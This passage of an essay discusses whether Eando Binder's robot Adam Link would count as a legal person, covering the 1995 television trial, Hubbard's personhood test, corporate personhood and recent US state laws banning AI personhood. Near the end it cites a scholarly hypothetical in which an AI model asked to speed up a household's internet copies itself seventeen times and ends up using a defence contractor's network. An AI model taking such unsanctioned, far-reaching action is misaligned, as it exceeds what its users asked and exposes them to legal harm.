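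The 1995 episode changes the story more, because Adam does kill Dr. Link. Apple TV's *I, Robot* gives the fullest account of the plot. A defence contractor has been paying Link to turn Adam into a weapon, and Link tries to erase Adam's gentle side because it gets in the way. Adam wakes during the procedure and kills him. He has no record of this until an experiment on his hardware sends him berserk in the courtroom and brings the memory back. He then plays the memory for the court, which can watch the death instead of having to decide, as Binder's jury did, whether to believe a robot's account.

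Cutler argues that any human would have fought back. This ties the killing to the question of what Adam is, which Binder never managed to do. In 1939 a jury could have cleared Adam of causing an accident without deciding whether he was a person, but in 1995 it had to decide. If Adam is property, Dr. Link was adjusting his own equipment and there was no person for Adam to defend, but if Adam is a person, Link was trying to destroy someone's mind while keeping the body working, which is close to murder.

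A plea of self-defence usually depends on what the defendant believed at the time. Adam describes having been in a dream-like state, and TV Tropes mentions a malfunction, so a prosecutor could challenge his plea by saying that he believed nothing and merely lashed out.

No jury hears that argument. Erickson, in *The Outer Limits*, says that Adam will be destroyed unless the defence can prove his "true humanity", and TV Tropes says that the court judges him human. But the judge rules only that Adam will stand trial for murder, which makes him enough of a person to be accused. The ruling doesn't acquit him or decide whether he may own property or vote.

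Even so, he gets a hearing on whether a robot can be charged with murder, with a judge listening to both sides. In the 1939 story, the authorities simply charged Binder's Adam. Adam wants the trial, although he could lose it. Dr. Link's daughter Mina, who thinks of him as a brother, asks him to run away with her, but he refuses because he believes people will accept him as human only if he faces his fate with dignity.

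As everyone leaves, the prosecutor, Carrie Emerson, walks into the path of a truck. Adam snaps the heavy restraints, which he could have broken at any time, pushes her clear and dies. TV Tropes and the film and television database TMDB say he saves Emerson, but Apple TV says he saves Colonel Birch, an officer who had threatened to ruin Cutler. TV Tropes calls the death a cruel twist, since Adam dies proving what he had just proved in court. But saving Emerson, who had argued that he was scrap, takes more forgiveness than saving a child. His death also cancels the trial, so no court decides whether a robot may kill to keep his own mind.

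## Would the law treat Adam Link as a person?

In the 1995 remake, a judge has to decide whether Adam can stand trial. The authorities in the 1939 story skip that step, which gives Adam his quickest argument. Only a legal person can commit murder, so by charging him with murder, the state has already conceded that he is one.

In *The Legal Rights of Robots* (1985), Robert Freitas, a California lawyer, reached the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He wrote that robots are property without rights or duties, so a robot can't commit a felony and a man it kills has not been murdered. On this view, the prosecutor should have dropped the charge against Adam Link. Immediately after making this argument, Freitas mentioned the 1964 television version as an entertaining episode.

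History is a problem for both of them, because courts have punished many defendants who were not persons in any full sense. Medieval European courts tried animals, and in 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child. English law also had the deodand. If an object such as a cart caused a death, its owner had to give it up to the Crown or pay for it. Parliament did not abolish the practice until 1846.

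Whether the sow was a legal person depends on the theory of personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes an orthodox view, which goes back to the American jurist John Chipman Gray, that a person is anything with either legal rights or legal duties. On this view, a court that punishes a sow for breaking a duty not to kill has made her a person, and Adam's argument succeeds in the same way. But this gains him very little, since nobody supposed that the sow could own property.

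American slavery is a closer parallel. Liebman cites *United States v. Amy* (1859), in which Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman counted as a "person" under a federal law against stealing mail. Taney wrote, "He is a person, and also property." A jury could therefore convict Adam of murder, and Dr. Link's nephew Tom could still own him.

Liebman also describes legal scholar Visa Kurki's newer theory, which makes better sense of such cases. Kurki treats personhood as a bundle that includes being answerable for crimes, being able to sue and own property, having one's life protected, and not being property. No single item is necessary or sufficient. The charge gives Adam one item from the bundle, the burden of being answerable for crimes. He could fairly complain that a state that holds him to a person's duties owes him a person's protections, but that is an argument for changing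 the law.

### Adam's abilities

Adam's plea in court is about what he is. Freitas thought a self-aware robot should count as a person if it spoke English and could make moral choices. The law professor F. Patrick Hubbard proposed a more careful test in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011). He imagines a university's computer system announcing that it is now a person and offering 70 per cent of its capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. Hubbard would let such a machine own itself if its behaviour met three conditions, unless there was a very good independent reason to refuse.

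Hubbard requires a machine to be able to interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication, but only at an ordinary human level. Adam easily meets this standard, since he learned to talk in weeks and argues his own case.

Hubbard also requires the machine to be aware of itself as an individual and to care about carrying out some plan for its life. A thermostat has a goal but doesn't care whether the room gets warm. The machine must care about surviving and see some purpose in its life beyond survival. That purpose can be trivial, like that of the man Hubbard borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, whose great pleasure is counting blades of grass.

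Here the evidence about Adam is mixed. In the January story he wants only to serve a human master and is ready to switch himself off, and a prosecutor could use both facts against him. But he chooses to switch himself off so that other people won't die, which suggests he has some idea of what he is giving up. By the July story he is fighting to go on existing. His business and his life with Eve would make a much better case for him, but they come after the trial.

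The remaining condition is the ability to live in a community with other persons, based at least on mutual self-interest. Hubbard deliberately sets a low standard, so the machine needn't love anyone or have a sense of justice if it understands what humans want and keeps to an arrangement that benefits both sides. He doubts that people would ever believe in a machine's moral sense, however good the evidence, and he points out that human societies often get by on self-interest too. Adam far exceeds this standard, but the men who hunted him might not meet it, since they never considered what they could gain by leaving him alone.

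Adam probably passes Hubbard's test. Hubbard's main worry about granting personhood is that machines might replace humans as the dominant species, which he thinks could justify denying or limiting their rights. A single robot in 1939 hardly poses that threat, though Eve and the later squad of robots make it less far-fetched. Passing would give Adam only ownership of himself, because Hubbard leaves the vote and other civil rights for a separate argument.

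The main objection to tests of ability is that many humans would fail them. A newborn baby has no life plan, and some adults with severe disabilities will never have one, yet the law treats them all as persons. If personhood depends on belonging to the human species, Adam's eloquence does not help his claim.

Hubbard answers that all humans are entitled to at least some degree of personhood without having to pass a test. But people justify their superiority to animals by pointing to reason and selfhood, so they can't consistently ignore the same qualities in a machine. This answer is convincing for Adam but less convincing for a robot with the mind of a two-year-old, which might get some lesser status even though an actual two-year-old is a person without having to show any ability.

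### Earning rights by good conduct

Adam's rescue of the little girl suggests a different argument, that he deserves rights because he has behaved well. Human defendants don't have to earn their rights this way. Even a convicted murderer remains a legal person, who can own a house and sue the prison for mistreating him. Adam has to prove that he is good before people will accept that he can be wronged, and if he behaved badly even once, he could lose his standing as well as his liberty.

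Still, conduct is useful evidence. Hubbard's third condition concerns living with others, and a jury can learn more about that from what Adam does in the street than from a speech. The law sometimes requires good conduct too. Immigrants applying for American citizenship must show good moral character, and parole boards consider how prisoners have behaved. But an immigrant whose application fails is still legally a person, while Adam would be scrapped.

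Hubbard gives a reason to grant rights first, at least provisionally, even though a trial period might also seem sensible for a kind of being nobody has met before. Machines, like children, may need to be "persons in training" before they can become fair-minded members of a community. Dr. Link successfully raised Adam on roughly this principle.

### Making somebody else pay

The law can deal with dangerous machines without deciding whether they are persons. Freitas recalls that in 1979 a robot made by Litton Industries killed a warehouse worker, whose family sued the company and won $10 million. Liebman describes the same general rule for AI, under which people and companies are liable for the foreseeable harm their products cause. The rule is harder to apply when a system's decisions are opaque or go against its maker's intentions.

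Liability would work strangely in Adam's case because his maker, Dr. Link, is the victim. If Dr. Link's heirs sued his estate over his death, they would be suing themselves. Anyone Adam injured during the hunt would have a more sensible claim, but if Tom is the heir, the money would come out of his inheritance, which would give him a strong reason to lock Adam up. Liability can compensate the injured and make owners careful, but it gives nobody a reason to listen to the robot.

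The law could instead make Adam answerable in his own name, as it does with companies. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, trace this idea to Pope Innocent IV, who is traditionally credited with describing monasteries in 1250 as fictitious persons. A monastery could have rights, but they differed in kind from a human being's because it had no soul. A railway company can own track and pay damages even though it has no mind of its own. So even if machines don't think, that alone wouldn't prevent Adam from being a legal person.

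Company status would let Adam hold money and sign contracts, as his business requires, but it would do little for him as a defendant. Shareholders own a company and can wind it up when they like, and this isn't considered killing.

### State laws on AI personhood

Liebman reports that no court or jurisdiction has recognized a robot or AI system as a person, with the doubtful exception of Saudi Arabia. In 2017 it announced that it was granting citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, probably as a publicity stunt. Several American states have since acted to prevent robots and AI systems from being recognized as persons.

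In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny AI personhood by statute. The law says that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was mostly worried about campaigners for nature and farm animals, but she also warned of a planned Texas brothel whose robots would have had workers' rights. One senator, explaining why machines shouldn't be on a level with humans, said, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." Nichols's first draft excluded all "animals", which would have included humans, so she added the word "nonhuman". She also added a sentence protecting companies.

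Utah followed with a section of its code, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), under which a government body "may not grant legal personhood to" AI or recognize AI as a legal person. The same rule covers ten other kinds of thing, including weather. Courts count as government bodies, and Liebman notes that the statute defines personhood as legal rights and obligations. Read literally, the statute would end Adam's trial, because a Utah court couldn't recognize his obligation not to kill. He would escape the murder charge, but he would also have no right to object if Tom sold him for parts. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law in January 2025, but a trial court dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide.

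Tennessee's law dates from April 28, 2026. According to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, the word "person" in the state's code doesn't include AI, software or "any type of machine". The last phrase fits Adam best, since Binder never gives him anything like a program. The bill's sponsors originally wanted to exclude machines from "life" and "natural persons" too, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

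Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with a ban. They may be including North Dakota, but Liebman found that the legislature there removed the ban from a 2023 bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person".

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. It defines AI as software or machines "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". A court applying this to Adam would disregard his speech about sentience, because the legislature would already have classed everything he said as simulation. The bill was still pending in late June 2026 and will lapse at the end of the legislature's 2025–2026 session unless it passes first.

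Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) gives that June date and lists pending bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. The list needs some caution because it also includes Tennessee's bill, which had become law two months earlier. Missouri's bill would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law.

The Oklahoma House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March. The bill stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, hopes to revive some of his AI proposals. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a similar measure in September, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

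Maynard and Camuel both want to stop people from using machines to escape responsibility. Maynard said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that his bill would prevent the use of AI to "avoid accountability". According to Buczek's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (2026), Camuel wants criminals who use AI to remain responsible for what they do. This concern is reasonable in a case like Litton's, but it has no bearing on Adam's, where nobody is using the robot as an excuse.

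Rost accepts that concern but objects to the permanence of the laws. They have no expiry date or provision for reviewing the science, so they would apply to a machine like Adam as firmly as to a chatbot. He suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah also have laws declaring embryos to be people. An embryo would fail every part of Hubbard's test, so these legislatures evidently don't base personhood on ability.

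### One body or many copies

Adam has a single body, so the court never has to ask which robot it is trying. Science fiction has led lawyers to expect such defendants. Since Čapek and Asimov, popular stories have usually given each robot its own body, kept robots distinct from humans, and expressed worries about humanity's future. Much recent legal writing on robots makes similar assumptions. It tends to define a robot as a physical machine and to draw its examples from cars, drones and humanoids, even when the subject is constitutional rights and a body hardly matters. This picture leaves out software with no single location and people whose actions are partly the work of software.

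Fiction may not be the only reason lawyers picture a robot as a physical machine. They spend much of their time on injuries, and solid objects usually cause physical injuries. Some legal scholars reject this picture, and Tennessee's legislators listed algorithms and software alongside machines.

Adam fits it closely because he has one metal body, one brain and one continuous memory, and a witness can point to him across a courtroom. Binder loosens the connection between mind and body only later, when Hilory takes control of Eve and Adam turns himself into a living man. Adam fits the worry about humanity's future less well, at least in 1939, because people then fear he will kill them rather than replace them.

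Present AI systems are very different from Adam Link. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that these systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that a single conversation may move between chips around the world. They imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell how many separate AI actors there were.

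Freitas described part of this problem in 1985. He imagined a robot that commits a felony while running an aggressive personality program and has switched to a mild one by the time the police catch it. Deactivating Adam would at least punish the same personality that was accused of the crime.

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law count companies instead of machines. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation" and AI systems would run it. The corporation could hold property and be sued. Each of its acts would need a secure digital certificate, so a court could trace it to the company and its owners. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a fine should deter them whether or not they are conscious. The argument depends on AI systems responding to incentives as predictably as Arbel and colleagues expect.

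Delaware may try something similar. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. One person or firm would have to keep the company adequately funded but would not be liable for its debts beyond that, except in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking. Officials could suspend the company, and the programme would end after 30 months. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that the legislature wouldn't consider the plan before 2027. Jenkins (2026), on a corporate law blog, asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, from liability. The comparison applies the old fear of robots to AI without a body.

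Hoel and Aguirre oppose both routes to personhood. They argue that company-like rights for AI would gradually lead to humans losing control, and they want a human being in charge of every system. They hold that the kind of rights people have by nature requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and belongs to a particular self. They think today's systems probably aren't conscious, and that even a conscious swarm of copies would have the wrong kind of consciousness. Adam avoids the objection about swarms because he has a single brain and unbroken memory, but he would still have to convince them that he is conscious.
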